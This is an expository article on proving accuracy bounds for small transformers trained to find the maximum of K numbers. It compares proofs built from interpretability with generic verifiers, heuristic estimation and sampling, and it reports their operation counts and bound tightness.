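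The program can now count correct sequences in large groups. Let $c$ be the number of positions, apart from the query's, that hold something smaller than $m$. For each combination of $m$, $q$ and $c$, the program tests every possible third token and counts how many pass. If $n$ tokens pass, then every way of filling the $c$ positions with those tokens gives a correct answer, which certifies

$$\binom{K-1}{c}\, n^{c}$$

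sequences at once. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the $c$ positions. Adding up all the groups and dividing by $64^K$ gives the accuracy bound.

Suppose $m = 50$, $q = 20$ and $c = 2$. There are 50 possible third tokens and 3 ways to place the two smaller numbers, so the group contains $3 \times 50^2 = 7{,}500$ sequences. If only 49 fails the test, the program certifies $3 \times 49^2 = 7{,}203$ of them. It does not certify the 297 sequences with a 49 in at least one of the two positions, although only three have a 49 in both.

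The model is proven to answer correctly on every sequence in a certified group, so the program only has to weight the groups differently to bound accuracy when inputs are not equally likely. The bound may be loose if the new distribution favours groups where the proof works poorly. Gross and colleagues also describe how to bound the log-loss, a measure of how much probability the model gives the right answer, by using the size of each margin as well as its sign.

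### The worst order

The positions still affect the scores through EQKP. An average-sized entry changes a key's attention relative to the other keys by about a third, so a pure sequence may pass in one order and fail in another. With 20 numbers, a single combination of tokens can have up to 92,378 orders.

Only two of these orders need checking. When the positions before the query are ranked by how much attention they attract, $p_j$, a copy of the third token may sit between two copies of the largest number. Gross and colleagues prove that swapping it with one of these neighbours never lowers the margin and swapping it with the other never raises it, so such an order is never strictly the worst. In the worst order, one of the two tokens can therefore take all the positions that attract the most attention and the other all the positions that attract the least. The program tries both arrangements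 and keeps the lower margin.

This argument works only because the proof deals with PVOU separately. Otherwise, a position could both attract a lot of attention and push the output towards the right answer, and the swaps would no longer have opposite effects. The worst case combines the worst order for the scores with the worst position for the output, which may not occur together in any real input. Gross and colleagues note that they could refine this step but didn't, because the positions have so little effect.

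### Lookup tables and the choice of wrong answer

For $K = 4$, these arguments reduce the cases to test from 16.8 million sequences to 178,816 combinations of $m$, $q$, $c$ and third token. Each test also takes much less computation than running the model. The program multiplies out the five tables once at the start, so each test mostly involves looking up entries and calculating a softmax over $K$ scores.

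With $v$ possible tokens (64 here), the number of tests grows as $v^3K$. Each test needs about $K$ steps for the softmax, so the total computation grows as $v^3K^2$. Multiplying out the tables doesn't change this growth rate, because the vectors inside the model have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. The computation for brute force grows as $v^{K+1}Kd$, which is exponential in the input length $K$.

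The program needs one more simplification to keep each test this fast. The model answers a pure sequence correctly only if the largest number beats all 63 wrong answers, and comparing them one by one would take about 64 times as much computation. The program instead stores, for each token that might appear, the smallest margin that attention to it gives $m$ over any wrong answer. It stores a similar figure for the direct path, then combines these figures even when they refer to different wrong answers.

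This can reject a sequence that the model gets right. In the most closely studied model, full attention to the largest number usually puts its logit at least 7 above the nearest rival's. Suppose the gap is exactly 7 for the number 50, and the input is 49, 49, 50, 20. The head gives the 50 about 63 per cent of its attention, which contributes $0.63 \times 7 = 4.4$ to the program's margin. The 49s get the other 37 per cent and contribute $-0.37 \times 21.7 = -8.0$. The total is negative, so the program rejects the input. But the 4.4 is the lead over the nearest rival, and the −8.0 applies to the lead over 49. If the 49s affect the logits for 50 and the nearest rival equally, the true margin is 4.4 over that rival and 5.7 over 49.

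When every position except the query's holds the largest number, there is no third token to loop over. There are only about $v^2$ such cases, so the program can compare every wrong answer with the correct one in full.

### The bound on 151 models

The cubic proof gives an average accuracy bound of 0.9531, with a standard deviation of 0.0087 across the 151 models. Since their true accuracy averages 0.9992, the tightness is about 0.954. The program uses about $2^{25}$ operations, or 34 million, which is two for every possible input. Brute force takes four million times as many operations by Gross and colleagues' count, and about 30,000 times as many by the lower estimate.

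Near ties probably account for most of the missing 4.6 percentage points. If the program failed the number just below the maximum whenever at least two of the first three positions held smaller numbers, and passed everything else, it would lose 4.6 per cent of all inputs and return a bound of 0.954. This reconstruction is rough because the failures differ between models, but it shows that the loss could come from a narrow class of inputs.

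The models get nearly all of these inputs right. The cubic proof can't establish this because it allows for combinations of tokens, positions and wrong answers that no single input produces.

### Longer inputs

Gross and colleagues reused the proof on 604 more models, trained to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. They estimated the true accuracies by sampling, because running these models on every input was no longer feasible.

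| Task | Brute force | Cubic proof | Accuracy | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers from 0 to 63 | $2^{47}$ operations | $2^{25}$ operations | 0.9992 | 0.953 ± 0.009 |
| 5 numbers from 0 to 63 | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 0.9990 | 0.941 ± 0.011 |
| 10 numbers from 0 to 63 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 0.9988 | 0.914 ± 0.021 |
| 10 numbers from 0 to 127 | $2^{96}$ | $2^{31}$ | 0.9972 | 0.882 ± 0.012 |
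| 20 numbers from 0 to 63 | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 0.995 | 0.884 ± 0.040 |

The cubic proofs for 5, 10 and 20 numbers took under two minutes. Brute force for 20 numbers would need about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, so it would be infeasible even if that estimate were a thousand times too high. The 20-number case is the strongest evidence that the method is useful, since with four numbers exhaustive testing is feasible and gives a better answer.

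The bound gets looser as the input gets longer, while the sampled accuracy hardly changes. This may be partly because near ties become more common. The share of inputs that contain the number just below their maximum is $1-(63/64)^K$, which rises from 6 per cent with four numbers to 27 per cent with 20. Near ties can't be the whole explanation, though, because doubling the vocabulary makes them rarer but still lowered the bound for 10 numbers from 0.914 to 0.882.

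None of these runs needed a new proof. Once the researchers had written $C$ and $Q$, they could apply them to any model of the same architecture trained on the same task, much like a generic verifier. But a different task or architecture may need new mathematics. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a later paper that tries to extend these proofs, calls writing them by hand the key bottleneck for larger models.

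### How little the proof uses the learned mechanism

The cubic program calculates with the trained weights, but its design relies on very few facts about them. For any weights, the split into circuits is exact and the convexity lemma holds, even if attention doesn't increase with the size of the number. Grouping the inputs by their largest number follows from the task, although it works well only because the head attends to that number. Inspecting the weights mainly showed that positions matter little, which suggested that the proof could assume the worst case for them without loosening the bound much.

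Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs up to this stage use observations about which inputs or directions matter more or, at most, the idea that the model attends to the largest number and everything else is noise. They say only their shorter proofs depend on how the head comes to favour larger numbers.

They also measure how much of a model a proof leaves unexplained. Their measure, the unexplained dimensionality, is the count of free numbers needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's structural assumptions hold. Brute force treats the model as an arbitrary list of 64 logits for each of $64^4$ sequences, or about $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof treats it as five arbitrary tables with 12,800 entries in total, in line with the published figure of about $2^{14}$.

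This is a huge reduction from brute force, but the model has only 8,320 weights, so the description that the cubic proof works from is longer than the list of weights. The proof doesn't use the fact that EQKE is almost a single pattern, that its key side rises steadily with the size of the number, or that the diagonal of EVOU is dominant.

Gross and colleagues expect the lemma to apply beyond finding a maximum, to element retrieval in general, where the model has to pick out one of the items in its input. For a model that finds the smallest number, for instance, one could reverse the numerical ordering and use the same argument.

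Someone who knew only the task and the architecture could therefore have written nearly all of this proof before anyone trained a model. They would have had to run the program on the trained model to learn whether the bound was good, but any bound it returned would be sound. The bound of 0.953 is good evidence that a proof designed for the task and the architecture can replace exhaustive testing, but much weaker evidence that reverse engineering the weights was necessary.

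## Shorter proofs and how small errors compound

The cubic proof spends most of its computation on combinations of three tokens (the largest number, the query and one other). Gross and colleagues also wrote 100 proofs that never loop over more than two tokens at a time, which reduces the main part of the computation from $v^3$ to $v^2$ steps for a vocabulary of $v$ tokens. They can't test every possible third token, or compare every wrong answer for each pair of largest number and query. They have to replace many cases with one worst case, and the bound is useful only if the merged cases behave alike in the trained model. These proofs therefore depend far more on facts about the weights than the cubic proof does.

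### Giving up on near ties

The shorter programs take a table of gaps as an extra input. The table holds a gap $g$ for each combination of largest number $m$, query token and number of smaller tokens. The program runs one test to check whether the model is right whenever every smaller number is at least $g$ below $m$. If the test succeeds, the program counts all those inputs as correct. It counts every input with a closer number as wrong.

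Suppose again that $m = 50$, the query is 20 and two other positions hold smaller numbers. The cubic program tested 50 possible third tokens for this group. With a gap of 3, a single test covers every choice from 0 to 47. If it succeeds, it certifies $3 \times 48^2 = 6{,}912$ of the group's 7,500 sequences.

The test combines worst cases from different tokens by pairing the most attention that any allowed token could draw with the most harm that any allowed token could do per unit of attention. The same separation of scores from values makes generic verifiers loose on attention, but here the gap between the maximum and the other numbers limits the effect. In the most closely studied model, the logits that a token contributes under full attention typically span about 43, so the test has to allow for harm of that size. Full attention to the largest number usually gives it a lead of at least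 7. A number one below the maximum gets about 0.3 times the maximum's attention, so the test must allow for weighted harm of $43 \times 0.3 \approx 13$, which is enough to overturn the lead. The weighted harm falls to about 1.1 for a number three below the maximum and 0.3 for a number four below.

The bound is sound for any table of gaps, since a bad table only makes more tests fail or discards more inputs. However, Gross and colleagues say their simple method of finding good gaps takes longer than running the model on every input, although they expect it would be easy to speed up. Their operation counts include checking the gaps but not finding them. The gaps they found were typically between 1 and 5, and the closer inputs they discarded make up about 6.9 per cent of all sequences.

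### Adding two terms that share a variable

The head's contribution to the margin depends on the largest number $m$ and the wrong answer $w$. The direct path's contribution depends on $w$ and the query $q$. Finding the smallest total over $m$, $w$ and $q$ takes about $v^3$ steps. Minimising each term separately takes only about $v^2$, but the two minima may occur at different wrong answers.

Gross and colleagues reduce this loss with what they call the mean+diff trick. Write $f(m,w)$ for the head's term, $g(w,q)$ for the direct path's term and $\bar g(w)$ for the average of $g$ over all queries. Then

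$$\min_{m,w,q}\big[f(m,w)+g(w,q)\big] \;\ge\; \min_{m,w}\big[f(m,w)+\bar g(w)\big] + \min_{w,q}\big[g(w,q)-\bar g(w)\big].$$

The program adds the average to the head's term, where the wrong answers match, and takes a separate worst case only for the remainder.

Suppose there are two wrong answers, A and B. The head gives the right answer a lead of 7 over A and 12 over B. Depending on the query, the direct path adds 1 or 2 to the lead over A and subtracts 3 or 4 from the lead over B, so the smallest possible lead over either is 8. Minimizing the head's lead and the direct path's effect separately gives a bound of $7 - 4 = 3$. The trick adds the direct path's average effect, +1.5 for A and −3.5 for B, to the head's leads, which makes both 8.5. The direct path never falls more than 0.5 below its average, so the bound is 8, which is exact.

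The inequality holds for any $f$ and $g$. If $g$ is always within ε of its average, the bound is at most 2ε too low, whereas minimizing separately can give a bound that is too low by any amount. If $g$ depended strongly on the query, the trick could give a worse bound than minimizing separately. The trick works on these models because the direct path mostly adds the same bias towards larger numbers for every query.

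The trick roughly doubles the sub-cubic proof's average bound, from 0.349 to 0.702. Both versions use about $2^{21}$ operations, or one for every eight possible inputs. The saving over the cubic proof grows with the vocabulary. For ten numbers from 0 to 127, the sub-cubic proof used $2^{24}$ operations instead of $2^{31}$, but its bound was 0.622 instead of 0.882.

### Treating the scores as one pattern

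Even this proof multiplies four smaller matrices to get the token-to-token score table, EQKE, which takes about $v^2 d$ steps, where $d$ is the width of the head. Gross and colleagues avoid this multiplication by using the fact that the table is nearly a single pattern, since its first singular value is about 620 times the second. The program calculates with that pattern exactly and only bounds the remainder.

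Since only differences between scores affect the softmax, the program has to bound the difference between any two entries in the same row of the remainder. One bound uses the remainder's largest singular value, σ. Multiplying the remainder by a vector with a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere subtracts one entry of each row from another. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, and the matrix can't stretch any vector by more than a factor of σ, so the difference is at most $\sqrt2\,\sigma$.

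The other bound, the max row-diff trick, works on a product $AB$ without multiplying it out:

$$\max_{r,i,j}\big[(AB)_{ri}-(AB)_{rj}\big] \;\le\; \max_r \sum_k |A_{rk}|\,\max_{i,j}\big(B_{ki}-B_{kj}\big).$$

For each row of $B$, the program finds the difference between the largest and smallest entries. It then adds up these differences, weighted by the absolute values of the entries in a row of $A$. It can do the same for the direct path, which is a product of two matrices.

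| Sub-cubic proof, four numbers from 0 to 63 | Average bound | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| All token tables multiplied out | 0.702 ± 0.033 | $2^{21}$ |
| The same without mean+diff | 0.349 ± 0.080 | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank scores | 0.675 ± 0.035 | $2^{22}$ |
| Low-rank scores, singular values only | 0.284 ± 0.072 | $2^{22}$ |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 ± 0.062 | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | 0.0000034 | $2^{21}$ |
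| Scores at quadratic cost | 0.316 ± 0.037 | $2^{21}$ |
| Scores and direct path at quadratic cost | 0.283 ± 0.036 | $2^{21}$ |

The tiny bound in the sixth row amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably sequences that repeat one number four times, which the program checks one by one. A rough calculation shows how a singular-value bound can fail this badly. Entries of the direct path have a typical size of 2.54, and a 64 × 64 table with entries of that size, built from vectors of width 32, has a largest singular value of at least 29. Applied to the whole table, the bound would allow the direct path to change a margin by 41, far more than the usual lead of 7.

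None of the proofs after the first row saves computation on these models. Their savings are asymptotic and would appear only with a much larger vocabulary or wider vectors. Every version also still multiplies out EVOU, the table of what attention to each token adds to the outputs, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with little computation. At this size, the later rows mainly show how quickly a bound weakens when the program can no longer multiply other matrices.

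### Why more understanding goes with worse bounds

The unexplained dimensionality, the count of free numbers a proof leaves open, falls from about $2^{14}$ for the cubic proof to $2^{13}$ for the basic sub-cubic proof and $2^{12}$ for the proof with low-rank scores. Only the last is clearly below the model's 8,320 weights.

Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, which Gross and colleagues offer as suggestive evidence that short proofs require understanding. The correlation is partly built into the measure, though, because a program must work through every entry of the tables the proof treats as arbitrary. The measure can even rise when a proof uses more structure, from $2^{12}$ with low-rank scores alone to $2^{13}$ when the direct path is also treated as low-rank.

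They also tested whether a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound at a fixed proof length. The explanation treats the score table as a single pattern, so the ratio of the first singular value to the second measures how well the explanation fits each of the 151 models. For the strategy that bounds the remainder by its largest singular value, tightness increased with this ratio, and a straight line accounts for 41 per cent of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.41$). The slope is modest, since an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, or 130, corresponds to an increase of about 0.026 in tightness. With longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, $R^2$ ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

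The trend was clearest for this strategy, where it is also least surprising. The remainder's largest singular value is close to the second singular value of the whole table, so the quantity on the horizontal axis enters the bound almost directly. The result confirms that a poor fit weakens the proof, but it is not independent evidence that tightness measures understanding in general.

Across all the strategies, the relation reverses, and proofs that use more of the explanation have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. They use more of the explanation to shorten the proof, and a shorter proof keeps less information about the weights. Unless the explanation fits the weights perfectly, the program must use the worst case for whatever is left out. They also suggest that the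 loose bounds point to gaps in their understanding of the model.

Comparing proofs of equal length is a fairer test of an explanation. At about $2^{21}$ operations, the mean+diff trick doubles the bound, and the right treatment of the direct path raises it from almost zero to 0.633. The explanation suggested where these tricks would help, but every version of the proof gives a valid bound, so a program could also try them all and keep the best one. Gross and colleagues describe running every strategy on a model and inferring its structure from the ones that give the best bounds. For example, if subtracting the average over queries tightens the bound on the direct path, the queries must share a strong common pattern.

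### Small errors that multiply

The average bound falls from 0.675 to 0.316 when the program bounds the scores with quadratic compute, which lets it read each weight matrix but not multiply the large ones together. Gross and colleagues first remove the leading patterns from each of the four factors of EQKE, two from each embedding matrix and one each from the query and key matrices. Multiplying out the pieces gives 36 terms, and 35 of them have at least one factor that is a simple pattern, so the program can calculate them exactly with little compute. The last term is the product of the four leftovers.

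Each leftover looks like noise, with roughly normally distributed entries, and their product is small. For the most closely studied model, the largest difference within a row of the product is 1.85. Whether a program can prove that the product is small depends on how much multiplication the program is allowed to do.

| Method of bounding the leftover product | Largest difference within a row |
|---|---|
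| Multiply all four matrices and read it off | 1.85 |
| Double the largest entry of the product | about 2.0 |
| Row-difference bound on two partial products | 5.67 |
| √2 times the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| √2 times the four largest singular values multiplied together | about 43 |
| Row-difference bound, one matrix at a time | 97.06 |
| √2 times the four Frobenius norms multiplied together | 2,732 |

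(The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and it is as cheap to compute as the matrix-by-matrix bound.)

The model divides its scores by $\sqrt{32}$, which reduces the true error of 1.85 to 0.33, about a quarter of the difference between neighbouring integers. The bound of 97 becomes 17, about the difference between integers 14 apart. The program then can't rule out that a number up to 14 below the maximum gets as much attention as the maximum. Every other number is either equal to the maximum or at least 14 below it in only about $(51/64)^4 = 40$ per cent of inputs. The average bound for this treatment, 0.316, is lower than that because the maximum must get clearly more attention than smaller numbers, not just an equal amount.

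The loss comes from the absolute values in the row-difference formula. Suppose a row of $A$ is (1, −1) and both rows of $B$ are (0, 3). The product's row is (0, 0), so the true difference is zero. The formula adds a range of 3 for each row of $B$ and returns 6, because the absolute values remove the signs that make the two contributions cancel. The same loss occurs when interval propagation bounds a weighted sum by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. In both cases, the program keeps a range for each intermediate number but no record of how the numbers vary together. CROWN avoids this loss across successive linear steps by multiplying the coefficients together before taking a worst case, a step that the shortest interpretability-derived proofs skip to save computation.

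A sum of 32 terms of equal size and random sign is typically about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times the size of one term, but the sum of their absolute values is 32 times that size. Each further multiplication can therefore inflate the bound by a factor of about 5.7. The measured inflation over three multiplications was a factor of 52, or about 3.7 per multiplication. This is probably below 5.7 because the exact value of 1.85 is itself the worst case over all the rows. The inflation would be larger with wider matrices.

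Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error and consider it a key obstacle to short proofs. They speculate that even when random errors don't build up across a network, there is often no short, human-readable reason why. On the Max-of-K model, a proof can avoid the problem by multiplying out the four matrices, which takes only about $2^{19}$ operations, a quarter of the whole proof. The problem would matter for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, where the score table alone would have 2.5 billion entries.

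Gross and colleagues also checked whether the leftovers lack structure. They replaced the entries of the four matrices with random values drawn from the same distributions and recomputed the largest difference 100 times. The average was 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the trained model's 1.85 is about four standard deviations above the average. The model's errors are larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that training tolerated these errors because large maxima usually have more space below them. The leftovers therefore had some structure in combination, although they looked like noise in each matrix separately, and this structure made the error worse.

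### Estimates in place of worst cases

In slides on the work, Gross and colleagues list three possible remedies: fine-tuning, sampling and heuristic arguments. Fine-tuning would change the weights, so the guarantee would apply only to the altered model. A heuristic argument leaves the model unchanged and replaces the worst case with a best guess. It treats the parts of a calculation as unrelated unless the explanation gives a reason to think they are related.

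In the test with random matrices, treating the four leftovers as independent noise gives an estimate of 1.31 for the largest difference, which is much closer than 97 to the true value of 1.85. Adding three standard deviations raises the estimate to only 1.70. Both estimates are below the true value, so a proof that relied on either would rest on a false statement.

The Alignment Research Center, which also funded the Max-of-K proofs, has made heuristic estimation its main project. *Competing with sampling*, its 2025 progress report, sets a target for an estimator that receives a network's weights and an explanation and predicts the network's average output. Within the time it takes to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, the estimator must achieve a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, which is the expected squared error of averaging that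 many samples. The estimator could meet this target if the explanation just stated the answer, so the full version measures its average error over a family of questions about the network.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that the Alignment Research Center has not formally defined. This means that its answer must follow from the network's structure, without the assumption that the inputs tested are representative. Suppose the only structural argument available implies an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 inputs and return $100/2^n$ for a network with $n$ input bits. The explanation behind the estimate can be as long as the list of weights, and people don't need to be able to follow it. The Max-of-K proofs, by contrast, started from an explanation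 that people could read.

The most complete result so far is for random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. The algorithm uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running any input through it. It describes the input distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, the covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. It then updates the cumulants layer by layer. It computes the effect of each matrix multiplication exactly and approximates each nonlinear step with a truncated series.

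In this setting, if the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$, because most of the correlations it ignores weaken as the network gets wider. The worst-case bound on the product of leftovers instead gets looser with width, because there are more absolute values to add up. The algorithm's scaling depends on special treatment of cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, since these don't shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues removed that treatment, the error stopped falling.

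For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, if $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

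The theorem bounds the error averaged over random choices of weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimate for any one network is close, or that it is conservative. Wu and colleagues measured the estimates' accuracy by comparing them with averages over $2^{34}$ random inputs. An accuracy bound from Gross and colleagues needs no such check, because it holds for every possible set of weights.

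Ordinary sampling can estimate average accuracy on Max-of-K much more tightly than a proof can bound it. The cubic proof uses $2^{25}$ operations, enough to run the model on about 670 random inputs, assuming 50,000 operations for each. The standard error would be about 0.001, compared with a gap of 0.046 between the proved bound and the true accuracy. A heuristic method that only matched sampling would add little here.

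The case for heuristic estimates is stronger for rare failures, which a sample of reasonable size would probably miss. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of their four-layer networks so that the average output was the probability of an unusually high value. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their algorithm estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error below 30 per cent. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event and so give an estimate of zero.

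Neither result covers a trained transformer. The networks in the 2026 paper have no attention layers, and their weights are independent random numbers. The Alignment Research Center had reported progress on trained two-layer MLPs in 2025, but Wu and colleagues still list trained networks as a key challenge. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary sampling, perhaps because its weights stopped being random during training. They propose splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and expect finding the structured part to require access to the training process.

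## Both methods applied to the same theorem

A short literature search found no experiment in which anyone ran auto_LiRPA, α,β-CROWN, Marabou or an SMT solver on Max-of-K, or on any other transformer alongside a proof built from its reverse-engineered weights, though one may exist. Gross and colleagues compared their proofs with brute force and with each other. Ataei ran CROWN and α-CROWN on every head of GPT-2 small, but compared them with another generic method. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested synthetic attention blocks and small image classifiers. One can still work out on paper what a generic verifier would have to do to prove the Max-of-K accuracy bound.

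The calculations below apply both methods to the same theorem and don't come from any published source. Most use an idealised model defined by only two numbers. Each step in token size raises a key's score by 1.236, and full attention to a token raises that token's logit 21.68 above all the others. The idealised model leaves out the positions, the direct path and every irregularity in the tables, so it shows how the methods differ but can't predict what they would achieve on the trained weights.

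### Stating the theorem as boxes

"The output is the largest input" doesn't fit the format of a verification instance directly, because the required output changes with the input. Even if it did, a single box over all inputs would give an accuracy bound of zero. Each of the four scores could lie anywhere from 0 to 63 × 1.236 = 77.9, so the verifier would have to allow for a head that gives the largest number only $5\times10^{-35}$ of its attention, and it couldn't prove that any margin is positive.

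The obvious remedy is to treat each possible maximum separately. If the maximum is 50, the output condition is fixed: the logit for 50 must exceed the other 63 logits. The inputs with this maximum must be split into several boxes, because the 50 can be in any position and can occur more than once. Each choice of which positions hold a 50 gives one box, in which every remaining position can hold anything from 0 to 49. With four positions, there are 15 such choices. Repeating this for every maximum from 1 to 63, and adding the input of four zeros, gives 946 boxes that together contain every input exactly once.

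The remaining positions must be limited to tokens no larger than 49. If they could also hold a 50, a verifier with separate intervals for scores and values would have to allow for three tokens that receive as much attention as a 50 but copy a 49. Its lower bound on the margin would be 21.68 × (¼ − ¾) = −10.8.

The verifier also needs a description of the tokens. Each token is one of 64 vectors, usually encoded as a list of 64 entries with a 1 for the token that is present and zeros elsewhere. If the first 50 entries could each vary freely between 0 and 1, they could all equal 1, which would give a score of 1.236 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1,514, compared with 60.6 for the actual token 49. Also requiring the entries to add up to one brings the highest score back to 60.6, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. For a fixed query, the verifier can then read each score's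 limits from the score table.

### Certifying the idealised model

Suppose one position holds the maximum $m$ and the other three hold smaller numbers. Each of the three gets at most $e^{-1.236} = 0.29$ times the maximum's attention, so the maximum's share is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3\times 0.2905} = 0.534 .$$

In the worst case, the other three all raise the logit of the same wrong answer, and the margin is 21.68 × (0.534 − 0.466) = 1.49. This is positive, so the verifier certifies the box. The calculation is the same for every maximum, and extra copies of the maximum can only increase the margin. The table gives the lowest margin for each count of positions that hold a smaller number, including the case of five numbers discussed below.

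| Positions with a smaller number | Lowest margin, four numbers | Lowest margin, five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 1 | 17.9 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 8.5 |
| 4 | – | −1.6 |

With four numbers, the verifier certifies all 946 boxes and proves that the idealised model is always right. Separate intervals for attention and output are enough, so the softmax needs no special treatment. These intervals lose precision for some wrong answers. In the earlier example, the bound on the margin of 50 over 40 was 1.5, while the true minimum was 11.6, but the loss doesn't matter here because the bound is still positive. For the nearest wrong answer, the bound is exact. On the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 loses the most attention and all of that lost attention goes to 49, so the verifier's worst case occurs on a real input.

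The trained models are harder to verify. A margin of 1.49 is smaller than a typical entry of the direct path. In the most closely studied model, full attention to the largest number usually gives it a lead of at least 7 over every other number, a much weaker guarantee than 21.68. Many boxes with a single maximum would therefore probably fail, and the verifier would have to divide those further. Boxes with a single maximum contain 97 per cent of all inputs, so if they all failed, the bound would be about 3 per cent.

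The nearest published result is the sub-cubic proof, which also takes separate worst cases for attention and harm and has an average bound of 0.702. That bound isn't an estimate of what a generic verifier would achieve, because the sub-cubic program discards near ties and merges different wrong answers to save computation, whereas a verifier would normally check every wrong answer separately.

### Adding a fifth number

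With five numbers and the same two constants, four copies of the next-lower number together draw 54 per cent of the attention, and the margin falls to −1.6. The idealised model therefore answers 50, 49, 49, 49, 49 with 49. A tighter relaxation can't help, because the verifier has found a true counterexample. This thought experiment applies only to the idealised model. Gross and colleagues trained separate models for five numbers, and those are right on 99.9 per cent of inputs.

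The model is wrong on only 315 of more than a billion inputs, one for each combination of five positions and 63 maxima. But every box with a single maximum contains one of these inputs. A verifier accepts or rejects each box as a whole, so it rejects all of these boxes and proves a lower bound on accuracy of only 0.039.

The cubic proof divides its cases by how many smaller tokens there are and which token they are. When the last position holds the maximum and the other four hold smaller numbers, only one choice of third token fails. The program discards the inputs that contain that token in one of the four positions and keeps the rest. It also loses some inputs whose query is the number just below the maximum. On the idealised model, its bound would be 0.984.

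A generic program could verify almost all the inputs with one more split, separating the single input in which all the other numbers equal $m-1$ from those in which at least one is $m-2$ or lower. In the second case, the four smaller numbers together receive at most 3 × 0.2905 + 0.0844 = 0.956 times as much attention as the maximum, so the margin is at least 0.49 even if they all contribute to the same wrong answer. The only inputs left unverified are the 315 that the model gets wrong. Branch-and-bound already divides ranges in this way, and it could find this split from the counterexample without an explanation of the model.

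### An exact test for lists of tokens

Ataei's algorithm for tokens that come from explicit lists can replace the intervals. The user chooses the direction in which to measure a head's output. If that direction is the difference between the columns of $U$ for two answers, the result is the head's direct contribution to the margin between them. In GPT-2 this requires freezing the scale of the final layer normalisation. Max-of-K has no normalisation, so the contribution is exact and only the direct path has to be added.

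Fix the maximum $m$, the query token $q$ and a wrong answer $w$. Let $D$ be the direct path's contribution to the margin, and let $h_j(t)$ be what full attention to token $t$ at position $j$ would add, including the effect of the position. As before, $g_t$ and $p_j$ are the token's and the position's factors in the attention. The margin is positive for every input in the class exactly when

$$\sum_j p_j\, g_{t_j}\big(h_j(t_j) + D\big) > 0$$

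for every permitted choice of tokens. Each term depends on one token, so the program can minimise the terms separately. The last position must hold $q$, and at least one position must hold $m$. To satisfy the second condition, the program finds the position where replacing the worst token with $m$ raises the total least. The general algorithm searches for the worst-case output by repeatedly halving an interval, but here the program only has to know whether the margin can reach zero, so a single evaluation is enough.

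This test also explains why the cubic proof uses pure sequences. If positions don't affect the output, the term for position $j$ is $p_j$ times a quantity that depends only on the token. Since $p_j$ is positive, the token that minimizes this quantity is the worst choice in every free position. The worst input therefore contains only the maximum, the query and one other token. A general method for ratios of sums thus gives the same short list that Gross and colleagues derived by comparing sequences.

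The test is tighter than the cubic program in two respects. It considers each position's effects on attention and the output together, while the cubic program takes the worst case of each effect separately. It also compares every wrong answer in full, while the cubic program mixes figures from different wrong answers.

This multiplies the number of steps by another factor of the vocabulary size. For $v$ tokens and $K$ positions, Ataei's bound on the running time gives about $v^2K$ steps for each pair of right and wrong answers, excluding the search, which this test doesn't need. There are about $v^2$ such pairs, so the total grows as $v^4K$. A program that repeated the work for each possible position of the maximum would need $v^4K^2$ steps, or $2^{28}$ for four numbers. Reusing the minima avoids this repetition, and counting only tokens that don't exceed the maximum leaves about 17 million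 terms. The table assumes five operations for each term.

| Task | Brute force | Exact test on lists (estimate) | Cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers from 0 to 63 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{26}$ | $2^{25}$ |
| 5 numbers from 0 to 63 | $2^{54}$ | $2^{27}$ | $2^{26}$ |
| 10 numbers from 0 to 63 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | $2^{28}$ |
| 10 numbers from 0 to 127 | $2^{96}$ | $2^{32}$ | $2^{31}$ |
| 20 numbers from 0 to 63 | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | $2^{29}$ |

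The exact test and the cubic proof require nearly the same amount of computation, even though the exact test uses no explanation of how the model works. The cubic proof's computation grows as $v^3K^2$, where $v$ is the vocabulary size and $K$ is the input length. The exact test's computation grows faster with $v$ but more slowly with $K$. Both would be impractical with a vocabulary of 50,000.

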